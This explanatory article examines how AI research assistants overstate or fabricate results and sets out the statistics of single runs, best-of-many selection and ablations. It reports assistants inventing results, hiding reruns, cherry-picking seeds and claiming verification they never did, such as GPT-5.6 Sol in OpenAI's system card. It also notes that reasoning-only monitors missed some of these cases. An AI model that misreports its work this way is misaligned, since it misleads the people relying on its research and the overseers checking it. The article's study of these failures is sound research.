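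If anything, the assistants erred in the opposite direction. They started with ambitious claims and dropped them as the results came in. In the personas run, the assistant tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. In the other run, a replication seemed to reverse the main finding until the assistant rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. The assistants also started helper programs, which returned invented or distorted results five times. The main assistant, which had instructions to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five.

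Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, and most expected the assistants to do worse than they did. Of the eleven who answered the relevant questions, seven thought the assistants would cherry-pick results or keep trying analyses until one looked significant, and four thought they would misreport an experiment. Nearly all also expected the assistants to get stuck in loops of technical errors, which didn't happen either. The assistants ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem but one.

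Kirgis and colleagues give five reasons why the papers were still bad. The first is poor judgment about what is publishable. The assistants settled important questions with small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, and their own reviews mostly rated the results a "weak reject" when the experts rated them a clear reject. The second is a lack of creativity after their first ideas failed. When a reviewer criticised an experiment, the assistants tended to narrow the claim instead of designing a better experiment.

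Third, the assistants were bad at abandoning a failing approach. The one working on the detector tried and rejected six approaches in fourteen hours, then spent the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although 110 hours were left before the original deadline. Fourth, the assistants misjudged their resources. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Fifth, the assistants acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift. As a result, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and a conference would have rejected them unread.

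The detector paper reported its numbers accurately but overclaimed in its "proof by example", described earlier, so an audit of the numbers would not have caught this.

The assistants could have found this mistake in their own files. Each had a separate reviewing program that was given only the finished paper and a conference review form. The programs' final reviews overlap a good deal with the experts' main objections.

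| Paper | The expert's objection | The assistant's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are stylistic and chosen to be nearly independent, the "friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | One measure may be circular | It is unclear how a fixed word list can measure wordiness and not topic |
| Personas | Heavy hedging hides what the assistant did and found | A 40-line hedged passage argues with hypothetical reviewers |
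| Detector | A few failed signals can't show that none would work | Failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that there is no advantage |
| Detector | The paper contributes little that is original | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

The self-reviews never recommended acceptance, but they mixed the serious objections in with many small ones, and the assistants gave them all similar weight. The assistants responded by adding caveats until they could call the paper honest, which made it harder to use. David Africa, one of the experts, found the result "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done".

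The assistants were less careful about reporting praise. They could also consult outside reviewing tools, and the most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting some early drafts. Both assistants cited that recommendation in their final reports as important context, even though the other tools and their own reviewer disagreed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested the same tool alongside reviewers who could see the artifacts and concluded that it can't be trusted on its own.

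It is unclear how far the good news about honesty extends. Kirgis and colleagues counted a paper as cheating only if it deceived the grader into rewarding an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early on a negative finding came close to cheating too. The sample was also only two papers. If one in ten reports by such assistants misrepresented an experiment, a sample of two would usually contain none of them.

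### Larger samples with broader definitions of failure

The worst published figures come from larger collections of AI-generated research. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which gave assistants research topics from machine-learning workshops, reports that the experimental results were invented or invalid in about 80% of the cases inspected. This figure combines invented results, which come from no experiment, with invalid ones, which may come from a real experiment with a flaw that makes it useless. It is also a poor estimate for current assistants, because the models are from 2025 and several generations behind the ones in the shadow evaluations.

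In *Into the Unknown*, 21 of 135 submissions (about 16%) passed an integrity check. The share of claimed speedrun improvements that were real was also about 16%, but the two figures measure different things and are unrelated. The integrity check applies to a whole submission, which can fail even if most of its statements are true. A false improvement is a single misreading of one result, and a long project can contain many of them without a false sentence in the final paper.

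### Reports from everyday work

Benchmarks give assistants unusual tasks, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model family that includes Sol, has some evidence about normal use. OpenAI took real conversations and coding sessions, mostly with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had GPT-5.6 Sol continue them from a certain point. A monitoring program then labelled bad behaviour in the continuations.

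In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did. But in coding sessions inside OpenAI, Sol was more likely to go beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI writes that in these sessions it has "observed instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". In one case, Sol changed a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, knowing it had not. When the user challenged it, Sol found that the script had assigned the known answer directly and that the integral had never produced it.

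This is one of the clearest published examples of an invented result, and it comes from the developer. OpenAI says the absolute rates of such behaviour remain low, but it gives no rate for fabricated research. The comparison it published for coding sessions covers severe actions, such as deleting data without permission, and it usually classes overclaiming success as a minor fault. Even if the rate across all coding sessions is low, it could be much higher among research reports, since most sessions don't end in a report.

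OpenAI also describes some tests in which the assistant's tools did not work or the coding task was impossible. The model's private reasoning sometimes included a plan to disclose the failure, but the final answer could still present unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases. Detecting them requires someone to compare the final answer with the execution log.

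Undisclosed shortcuts can also spoil measurements of what a model can do. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, tested Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls to one half. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose past 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

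Assistants also mislead people through ordinary bad analysis, even when the results they report are real. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low when evaluating other models, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setting had caused them.

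Epoch repeated the exercise in November 2026 with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the marks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models struggled to pick out the key findings of their research and preferred their own output to better human work.

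An assistant can fail a task in this test without making a false report, since an incomplete analysis fails even if the assistant describes it accurately. But the assistant's preference for its own output affects how far to trust its opinion of its work. Assistants have done better on some narrower tasks. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now automates part of that job.

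### Why assistants overstate their results

The best-documented cause of inaccurate reports of success is noisy feedback. Shi and colleagues found that chance affected speedrun results more than most configuration changes did, so an assistant that trusts single results there will often see improvements that aren't real. The evidence is observational, since nobody gave the same assistants a less noisy version of the task to see whether their verdicts improved. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the assistants in InnovationEval knew that the variation was random and made use of it.

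Luo and colleagues tested selective reporting in an experiment with swapped scores. Their two systems could see the test scores when choosing what to report, a flaw in the set-up that is fairly easy to fix. It's less clear that the same fix would help with an assistant that decides for itself to rerun the training.

Another possible cause is training that rewards apparent success. If the grader sees only an assistant's final answer during training, a convincing false report of success gets the same reward as real success, and the model may learn to produce such reports. This explanation is plausible and would fit the large differences between models that Shi and colleagues saw, but it remains a conjecture because none of these researchers trained the same model with and without such rewards.

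OpenAI suspects that Sol's misbehaviour comes partly from its greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort. An assistant that keeps attempting an impossible calculation has few options except to claim falsely that it succeeded. OpenAI has noticed stronger effects when the standing instructions emphasise persistence. This suggests a link, but OpenAI published no figures from a comparison in which only those instructions changed.

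Assistants may also overstate their results because they face no consequences for it. An unplanned comparison offers some evidence. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had inflated their results in InnovationEval. Whenever Sol stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its paper and sent back criticism. With this review, Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, whereas it had hidden its reruns in InnovationEval, where its job was to beat a score.

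So the same model can report honestly or not, which suggests that the setting matters a great deal. But the reviewer may not have made the difference, because the projects also differed in subject, software and what counted as a good outcome. A careful negative result can be a respectable paper but scores nothing as a new training method. Running InnovationEval with and without a reviewer who can see the list of runs would be an easy way to settle this, but nobody has published such a test.

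Lost context may be another cause. A project of several days produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software that runs the assistant replaces older material with summaries that leave out details. This could explain why assistants forget instructions. It would also fit the finding by Alfaqeeh and colleagues that most unsupported numbers are real ones attached to the wrong experiment.

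A software fault in the shadow evaluations provides a rough check on whether lost context was the main problem. It forced the assistant to restart from its files and a short summary 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personas run. If lost context were the main problem, the detector run should have gone visibly worse, but Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers or in how the assistants failed. This is weak evidence because it comes from two runs on different questions, and it concerns poor research more than false reporting.

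More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In trial runs, extended reasoning improved the assistants' papers and their literature reviews, which were bad without it, but the same basic failures remained.

### The comparison with human researchers

Defenders of AI assistants can correctly reply that human researchers overclaim too. *Frontier Lag* estimates that about half of the abstracts in academic evaluations of AI claim too much. Researchers also pick their best seeds, forget their failed attempts and see patterns in noise. It seems unfair to treat an assistant's mistakes as a defect of AI if a human author with the same deadline would have made them too.

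None of the studies above measured how often people's reports, made under the same conditions as the assistants', match what happened. To do that, researchers would have to give people and assistants the same tasks and budgets, keep complete records of both, and have the same auditors compare each report with its record. Owen and Bye compared the assistants' methods with SDPO, but did not audit how candidly its inventors had described their failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues had the people who wrote two human papers judge the assistants' papers, but no one examined the human papers in the same way. Epoch's employee standard sets a threshold for a piece of work but does not measure how often people make errors.

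There is therefore no direct evidence that AI assistants overclaim more than human researchers, or that they overclaim less. A reader deciding whether to adopt the learning-rate schedule doesn't need that comparison. If five in six claimed improvements in a project like this one turn out to be false, the reader should check this improvement, whatever the rate would have been among human researchers. The comparison matters more for policy, for example if a journal wants to require logs only from authors who use AI.

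The speedrun would be a good place to measure the human rate, because people enter the same contest under the same rules. Organisers could ask some of them to record every experiment and what they concluded from it. The contestants might object, and those who agreed would probably be more careful than usual. Without such records, the comparison is biased against the assistants, because the log contains all their mistaken hunches, while most of people's were never written down.

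## What a single run can and cannot show

Assistants that trusted single results on the speedrun were often wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how often to expect such errors, depending on the claim. One run can prove that something is possible, but it is weak evidence about how often that thing happens, and weaker still about whether one method beats another by a small margin.

### One success in one try

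Suppose a researcher gives an assistant a task once and the assistant succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it succeeds in all of n independent tries is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/n),

which is 5% for one try, 37% for three and 74% for ten. To show that the assistant succeeds at least 95% of the time, the researcher needs 59 successes in a row.

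A single success can be impressive and still reveal little about how reliably an assistant performs. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that leading conferences had singled out for praise and removed the new method from each paper's code. They asked an assistant built on GPT-5, a model now several generations old, to beat the baseline methods that remained. It tried each task three times and beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs. That run also beat the published method, which the assistant had never seen. The task was to explain which parts of a time series drive a model's predictions, and on one measure the run scored 0.589, compared with 0.463 for the published method and 0.448 for the baseline.

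The assistant averaged 0.329 over its three runs on that task, well below the baseline, but anyone who saw only the winning run might think it was as good as the researchers who wrote the paper. That run beat the baseline on only one of the task's two measures. On the other, it scored 0.525 and the baseline scored 0.573. One success in three tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

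The winning run showed that a method with that score exists, and anyone with the code can run it again. The 14 failures are evidence of how often the assistant finds such methods, not of how well this one works.

### One run against another

Most research claims are comparisons, and both sides of a comparison vary. Suppose the learning-rate schedule from the earlier example really saves one minute on average, and each program's training time has a standard deviation of two minutes, so about two-thirds of runs finish within two minutes of the average. The gap between one run of each program then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 minutes, because both runs vary. The true saving is small next to that, so a single comparison will give the wrong answer, with the old program finishing first, about 36% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

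More runs help, but slowly. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single run and δ the true gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a test at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 16 σ²/δ²

runs per side. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. For a one-minute saving, n is about 63, so the researcher needs 126 runs of roughly an hour each. A three-minute saving needs only about seven runs per side, because the gain enters the formula as a square.

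In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding assistants ten times in each configuration on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. Across 60,000 attempts, the gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model solved 19.8% of the problems in one run and 25.2% in another, with nothing changed. A gain of two or three points based on one run of each version may therefore be only random variation. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point gain takes 36 runs of each version, and detecting a two-point gain takes nine.

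The 25.2% and the 19.8% both came from runs at temperature zero, a setting that in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. Rounding and the way servers group requests still introduce tiny differences, which then grow. In one pair of attempts at the same problem, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. In one of the attempts, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

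*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested assistants on a task closer to research: improving a program that trains a model to predict flight delays. The score was the chance that the trained model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the assistants never saw. Six pairings of assistant software and language model each ran 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons of two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Three runs is the minimum under the guidance for MLE-bench, a well-known benchmark.

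Error bars in papers often leave out how much a score would vary if the model were trained again. They usually reflect the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared training recipes as if repeating a recipe would give the same score. When the team later changed only the random seed, the variance from training was about twice the variance from sampling the questions.

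Sometimes a few seeds are enough to compare two methods. *DAGent* (2026) reports three seeds for each version of a system that searches for information, and no seed reversed the ranking of its two training methods on any benchmark. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports one result that was consistent across seeds and one that was not. One way of training a model on its own answers raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points under all three seeds. Another, based on majority votes, raised it by 4.0 points under one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points under the others. A single run of each method could not have shown which result would hold under other seeds.

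### The best of many runs

The calculations so far assume that the researcher reports whatever the run produced. Some of Anthropic's automated researchers instead picked their seed by its result. Suppose the assistant does the same, trying ten seeds and reporting the fastest run, and that the new schedule has no effect, so both programs average 60 minutes. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, which is about three minutes here. The assistant will typically report about 57 minutes, the same result as in the running example, even though the schedule has no effect.

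Automated research makes this worse because runs are easy to start. If none of the hundred changes in a night of Karpathy's autoresearch had any effect, their scores would differ only by luck, but the loop would still keep about four of them because each new record looks like progress. The final record would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the true average, or five minutes in the example.

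*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how much selection inflates results in GEPA, a program that rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well. On two text-classification tasks, GEPA chose among about a hundred versions using only 16 validation examples. The winners' validation scores implied gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains, measured on new examples, were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Selection still inflated the results with 256 validation examples, but by far less. The implied gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

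The remedy is to run the winner again under new seeds. The winning run's luck does not carry over, so if the change is useless, the new runs will on average show no gain. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an assistant for aerospace control problems that works this way. The assistant first runs an unchanged baseline under several seeds to measure the noise. It then evaluates each later experiment on one seed to save compute, but accepts the best result only after fresh seeds confirm it.

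*AutoScientists* (2026) uses a rule that needs fewer runs to prevent "champion pollution", its term for promoting changes whose gain is only noise. The system accepts a change at once if it beats the current best by more than two standard deviations, and tests it with a second seed if the gain is smaller. This rule is sensible, but it lets through more noise than the threshold suggests. The difference between two single runs varies more than the result of either run, so a useless change will beat an ordinary earlier run by that margin about 8% of the time. A system that tries a hundred changes a night would produce several such cases.

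Keeping the best of several runs is still a good policy when the goal is a good product. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what a team would gain by running an assistant three times and keeping the program that did best on a set of 100,000 flights. On the hidden test, the median score was 0.0081 higher than for a single attempt. The winner's curse had little effect, because retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002. The programs differed in quality, and the evaluation set was large enough to identify the better ones. By contrast, a schedule that looks fast only because of a lucky seed will not be fast in later runs.

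Choosing the highest-scoring run without reading its code also favours runs that break the rules. Ten of the 312 flight-delay runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the evaluation examples, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

### How many announced wins are real

False wins pile up even without any cherry-picking, because most research ideas fail. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's ideas work, and that its test passes 80% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 ideas, 50 work and 40 of these pass. The other 950 don't work, but 190 of them pass as well. The assistant announces 230 wins, and only 40 of them, about 17%, are real. In general, if π is the share of ideas that work, s the share of working ideas that pass and f the share of useless ideas that pass, then the share of announced wins that are real is

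πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The result is close to the 16% of claimed speedrun improvements that were real, although nobody has measured whether these inputs fit that contest. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on rewarding people who contribute to open research contests, cites a study that provides an estimate of f for a similar contest. The study ran unchanged code 693 times on a benchmark modelled on the speedrun. From the scatter in the results, it estimated that a check with one seed would credit about one useless change in seven, even with a required minimum gain of 64 training steps. Using that figure instead of 20% raises the share of real wins only to 23%.

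The formula also shows that repeating the test raises the share of wins that are real. If an idea has to pass the original test twice, in independent runs, 32 of the 50 good ideas and 38 of the 950 bad ones get through, so 46% of the wins are real. With three passes the share is 77%, but only about half of the good ideas get through. The runs have to be independent, which means using a new seed each time.

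The share of announced wins that are real depends on π, the share of tested ideas that work, which nobody knows for today's assistants. It may well be lower than for human researchers, who can't try a hundred ideas in a night and so tend to discard the weak ones first. If only 1% of ideas work and each gets a single run of the original test, 4% of announced wins are real.

### A claim its authors withdrew

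Single runs can also produce false negatives, which get less attention. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a model that operates websites by looking at the screen and clicking. One of its characteristic mistakes was failing to click a filter for remote jobs on a recruitment site. An earlier draft reported that the model made the right click in none of 14 trials after training, and concluded that training could not fix this problem.

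Sahu and Pandey later repeated the training under five seeds. The trained models made the right click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test cases. The average was 53%, compared with 5% before training, and they retracted the claim. If the original 14 trials had been independent, the fact that all of them failed would have put the true success rate below about 19%. But tests of the same trained model tend to fail together, so when a round of training goes badly, testing the model 14 times adds little to testing it once.

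They also withdrew a positive result. With a single seed, success had risen from 47% to 82% as the number of training examples grew from 4 to 16. When they repeated the experiment with three different draws of the data, average success fell from 44% to 25%, then rose to 40%.

In ten runs of the hardest case, the results fell into two groups, one around 9% and the other around 80%, rather than following a bell curve. The average of 53% describes neither group, and the standard deviation doesn't show that training either mostly works or mostly fails. Five seeds were too few for a statistical test to detect the second group. The formulas above assume roughly normal scatter, so they can be badly off in cases like this.

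Repeating a run with only the seed changed can also produce a small error bar that leaves out most of the uncertainty. Sahu and Pandey trained models under eight seeds on each of three separately collected batches of data. The choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance in the hardest case, while the seed never accounted for more than 10%. When they drew the different datasets from a single batch instead, the measured scatter halved and the catastrophic failures no longer showed up.

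The flight-delay experiment also shows this limit. Its assistants developed their programs on flights from 2006, and the hidden test used 2006 flights too. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the programs and tested them on flights from 2007, only a third of the average gain remained. Hundreds of runs had measured the gain on 2006 data very precisely, but they had not shown that it would shrink on flights from another year.

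Sahu and Pandey also apply their scatter to a published gain of 7.7 percentage points on a phone-operation benchmark. They calculate that, with a standard deviation of 30 points, a single-run comparison would get the sign of the gain wrong 33% to 44% of the time. This is a warning about single-run comparisons, not evidence against that gain, because Sahu and Pandey did not rerun the experiment and the 30 points come from their own most erratic cases.

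### Variation between analysts

Repeating an experiment with new seeds doesn't show how much the result depends on the analysis, which stays the same in every run. A different analyst might have measured something else. Social scientists have studied how much this matters by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In one case, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

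*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated this kind of study with 150 copies of Claude Code. Each copy worked alone on ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund and answered six questions, including whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety copies measured volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found that it had fallen by about 4.6% a year. Both answers are correct because the fund's share price roughly doubled over the period.

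Within each group the assistants agreed almost perfectly, with the middle half of the estimates spanning 0.25 percentage points for dollars and 0.11 for shares. A researcher who saw only the dollar group would think the result very secure. Averaging all 150 estimates would give growth of about 1.8% a year, which is true of neither measure. More runs reduce random error, but someone has to decide what "volume" means to resolve this disagreement. The instructions did define how to measure the gap between buying and selling prices, and all 150 assistants found a decline, with a median of 6.2% a year.

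The choice of model also mattered. Every assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 used one standard statistic to judge whether the market had become more efficient, while 87% of those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used another. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which uses the 150-assistant experiment as its pilot, concludes that much of the spread is between models. If so, repeating an analysis a hundred times with one model will make the answer look more settled than it is.

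Gao and Xiao then let the assistants revise their work. Written criticism from AI reviewers led many to change their methods, but the spread of the estimates stayed about the same. Showing all the assistants the five top-rated reports had a much larger effect, and on some questions the estimates almost converged. The assistants were mostly imitating those reports. On trading volume, where the top reports disagreed, 78 of the 90 assistants that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among analysts who have read the same top-rated reports therefore does little to confirm a result.

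Some of these disagreements come from vague questions, so *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) specified in advance the quantity each assistant had to estimate. The study collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card dataset. The assistants still reached opposite conclusions because they chose different variables, statistical models and methods for calculating uncertainty.

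The wording of the request could change the conclusions substantially. Telling an assistant that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But assistants strongly encouraged to find support for the hypothesis declared it supported more often than those told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. An AI auditor read the full transcripts and rejected a third of all the analyses, which reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. The strongest instruction openly invited the assistant to search for a favourable result, so these figures show how much a determined user can influence an analysis rather than how much a typical user does.

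The training example involves similar choices. An assistant might start the clock when the program launches or when the first training step begins. It might tune the old schedule for an hour or not at all. Running the experiment with twenty seeds would repeat the same choices in every run.

### When one run is enough

Researchers who report single runs usually cite the cost of repeating them. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) states that full repeats in language-model training are "often prohibitively expensive". As a partial substitute, it checks whether the same trend appears with different numbers of machines, different connections between them and different model sizes. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, because a useless change has only about a 3% chance of winning in all of five independent settings. The argument is weaker if the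 settings share a seed or a data order, because they can then all be wrong for the same reason. It fails if researchers leave out the settings where the change lost.

Cost is a good reason not to repeat an experiment, but it doesn't make the single result more precise. It also justifies a single run much better when someone is training a very large model than when an assistant's runs take five minutes.

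A very large effect can justify a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median scatter, one run per side is enough to detect a ten-point gain. In the flight-delay experiment, every run that obeyed the rules beat the starting program, and the average gain was about 2.7 standard deviations. Any one of those runs would have been enough to conclude correctly that the assistants could improve that program on 2006 data, but not to tell which assistant was best.

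A single run doesn't show how much results vary from run to run, so the researcher needs another way to judge whether an effect is large. Repeating the baseline is often the easiest. Suppose the assistant runs the old program ten times and finds an average of 60 minutes with a standard deviation of two. If the new program's times vary about as much, a single run of it has to finish nearly five minutes faster than that average to be significant at the 5% level. The 57-minute run falls short of that, while a 50-minute run would easily be significant, provided the assistant had not picked it from a larger set.

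Some quantities also vary so little that one run is enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for a measurement of processing speed if it covers repeated batches of data, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable. The learning-rate schedule result needs more than one seed, even though it is measured in minutes. The time per training step hardly changes from run to run, but the number of steps needed to reach the target depends on how well the model learns, which varies with the seed.

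A claim that something can happen is the easiest kind to defend from a single run, as long as luck alone would almost never produce the result. Sahu and Pandey estimate that five runs or fewer are enough to show that training had some effect in their experiments, because the untrained model almost never made the right move. They estimate that telling two of their more erratic cases apart would take about 46 runs of each.

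*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports an assistant's best run because it aims to find out whether any run brings a new insight to a scientific problem, and one good idea is enough for that. Three further runs on each of six problems closely reproduced the gains from routine engineering, but gains that depended on an insight varied more. The paper therefore uses the best runs as a source of ideas to examine and does not rank assistants by them.

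## What it means when the whole system passes a test

Every repeat of a whole-system test measures all the changes together, whatever the seed. If an assistant changed three things at once, a hundred runs will give a precise figure for their combined effect but won't show how much each one contributed.

A pass in an integrated test shows that these parts, in this configuration, met this criterion on these inputs. That may be enough for someone who wants to use exactly that system on similar inputs. But it doesn't show which part mattered, whether the parts partly cancelled out each other's effects, or whether another build of the same idea would pass.

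### Three changes, one score

Suppose the assistant in the running example makes a third change, putting the training texts in a different order, in addition to the new schedule and starting values. It now measures the trained model on a test marked out of 100. The original program scores 70 and the changed one scores 73. Assume both figures are averages over enough runs that luck doesn't explain the difference.

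The new schedule might add five points while the new starting values subtract two and the order of the texts has no effect, or each change might add one point. Both possibilities give the same three-point gain, so more runs of the full program can't show which is correct. Removing the new starting values would raise the score from 73 to 75 in the first case and lower it to 72 in the second. Prime Intellect's best speedrun programs were like the first case, with several components that slowed training down.

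The table gives the score for every combination in these two cases and in a third. In the third case, the schedule and the starting values solve the same problem, so either one alone produces the full gain.

| Changes included | Worth +5, −2 and 0 | Worth +1 each | Schedule and starting values overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Schedule | 75 | 71 | 73 |
| Starting values | 68 | 71 | 73 |
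| Text order | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| Starting values, text order | 68 | 72 | 73 |
| Schedule, text order | 75 | 72 | 73 |
| Schedule, starting values | 73 | 72 | 73 |
| All three | 73 | 73 | 73 |

The usual ablation, leave-one-out, needs only the full program and the program with each change removed in turn (the last four rows). These four results are enough to tell the first two cases apart. But in the overlapping case all four score 73, so a researcher would conclude that none of the changes has any effect, even though removing the schedule and the starting values together would lose all three points.

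Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If the schedule and the starting values work only in combination, removing either one loses the whole gain, and the ablation credits six points to changes that brought three. Statisticians call this dependence of one change on another an interaction. For two changes, with u standing for the score, its size is

u(both) − u(first only) − u(second only) + u(neither),

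which is 0 if the changes don't affect each other. It is −3 in the overlapping case and +3 when the changes work only together. There is a cheap warning sign: without interactions, the losses in a leave-one-out ablation add up to the total gain. If they don't, something interacts, although a matching sum doesn't prove that nothing does.

Measuring every interaction among three changes takes all eight rows. This uses runs efficiently, because each one helps to measure every change. Four of the eight programs include the schedule and four don't, so the estimate of its average effect comes from comparing four runs with four others. Leave-one-out would need four runs of each of its four configurations, sixteen in all, to be as precise.

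Each added change doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten changes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An integrated test covers one of them, and leave-one-out testing covers eleven. Karpathy's autoresearch, at a hundred short runs a night, would need more than ten nights to try each combination once. If a researcher assumes that changes interact only in pairs, there are 56 quantities to estimate (the starting score, ten separate effects and 45 pairs), so 56 well-chosen runs could be enough.

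### How often removing one part misleads

Leave-one-out tests would usually be enough if interactions were rare. In *WhatWorkedBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common interactions are by running every combination of four or six on/off options in 36 small data-analysis tasks. In 24 tasks, at least one option helped in some settings and hurt in others, both by more than 5% of the range of scores. With a 10% threshold, this was true of 16 tasks.

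One of their examples is a search program that ranks scientific documents by the words they share with a query. One option makes the program record only whether a word occurs in a document, not how often. Another keeps the counts but gives each further repetition of a word less weight. Ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.384 with neither option, 0.544 with the first and 0.629 with the second. With both it was 0.544, because the first option removes the counts that the second adjusts.

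A researcher who starts with both options on and runs a leave-one-out ablation will find that removing the reweighting changes nothing, while removing the yes-or-no counting improves the ranking. Deleting both on that basis gives 0.384, the worst of the four results.

Ning and colleagues also show that it is possible to find the best configuration without knowing why it is best. They gave a standard statistical method the results for ten of the 16 combinations in each four-option task and had it predict the rest. It picked the best configuration in 15 of 22 tasks, but in 13 of those 15 it got at least one option's effect wrong by more than a tenth of the range of scores. An AI assistant that chose its own measurements found the best configuration in seven of 18 attempts and got every effect within that margin only once.

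The share of 24 in 36 may not hold for language model training, because these tasks are much smaller and a fixed seed removes the noise. The result does show that interactions large enough to reverse a conclusion are common even in simple programs.

### The argument among programmers

Software developers have argued about integrated tests since at least 2009, when the programmer J. B. Rainsberger gave a talk calling them a scam. His article *Beware the Integrated Tests Scam (was Integrated Tests Are a Scam)*, on The Code Whisperer, counts the paths such tests would have to cover. A web application with ten layers and three possible branches at each has 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, paths through it. Rainsberger supposes that thorough testing would take 100,000 integrated tests and that a team would write about 2,500 in a year. Each new test then adds far more to the team's confidence than to the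 share of paths it has checked. Rainsberger's *Integration Tests Are a Scam* adds that when a test fails, it is hard to know which part of the system is broken.

Tests of separate parts miss faults in how the parts connect. In the running example, the schedule might return the right learning rate for every step number, while the training program passes it the number of texts read so far instead of the step number. Each part would pass its own tests, but the combination would train badly.

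Rainsberger takes up this objection in The Code Whisperer's *Clearing Up the Integrated Tests Scam*, where he proposes testing each connection from both sides. A collaboration test runs the calling part against a stand-in for the other part, and a contract test checks that the real part behaves as the stand-in did. He argues that the pair gives as much confidence as integrated tests with less effort. This works only if someone has written the right pair for every connection. In a comment that Rainsberger reproduces in *Interlude Basic Correctness*, the tester James Bach called it a "dangerous presumption" that some other test covers a given step.

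Rainsberger's position is milder than his slogan. He keeps a few integrated tests for software he didn't write, and he doesn't object to tests that show customers their features work. In 2023 he added a note apologising for the article's abrasive tone, though he still doesn't trust integrated tests.

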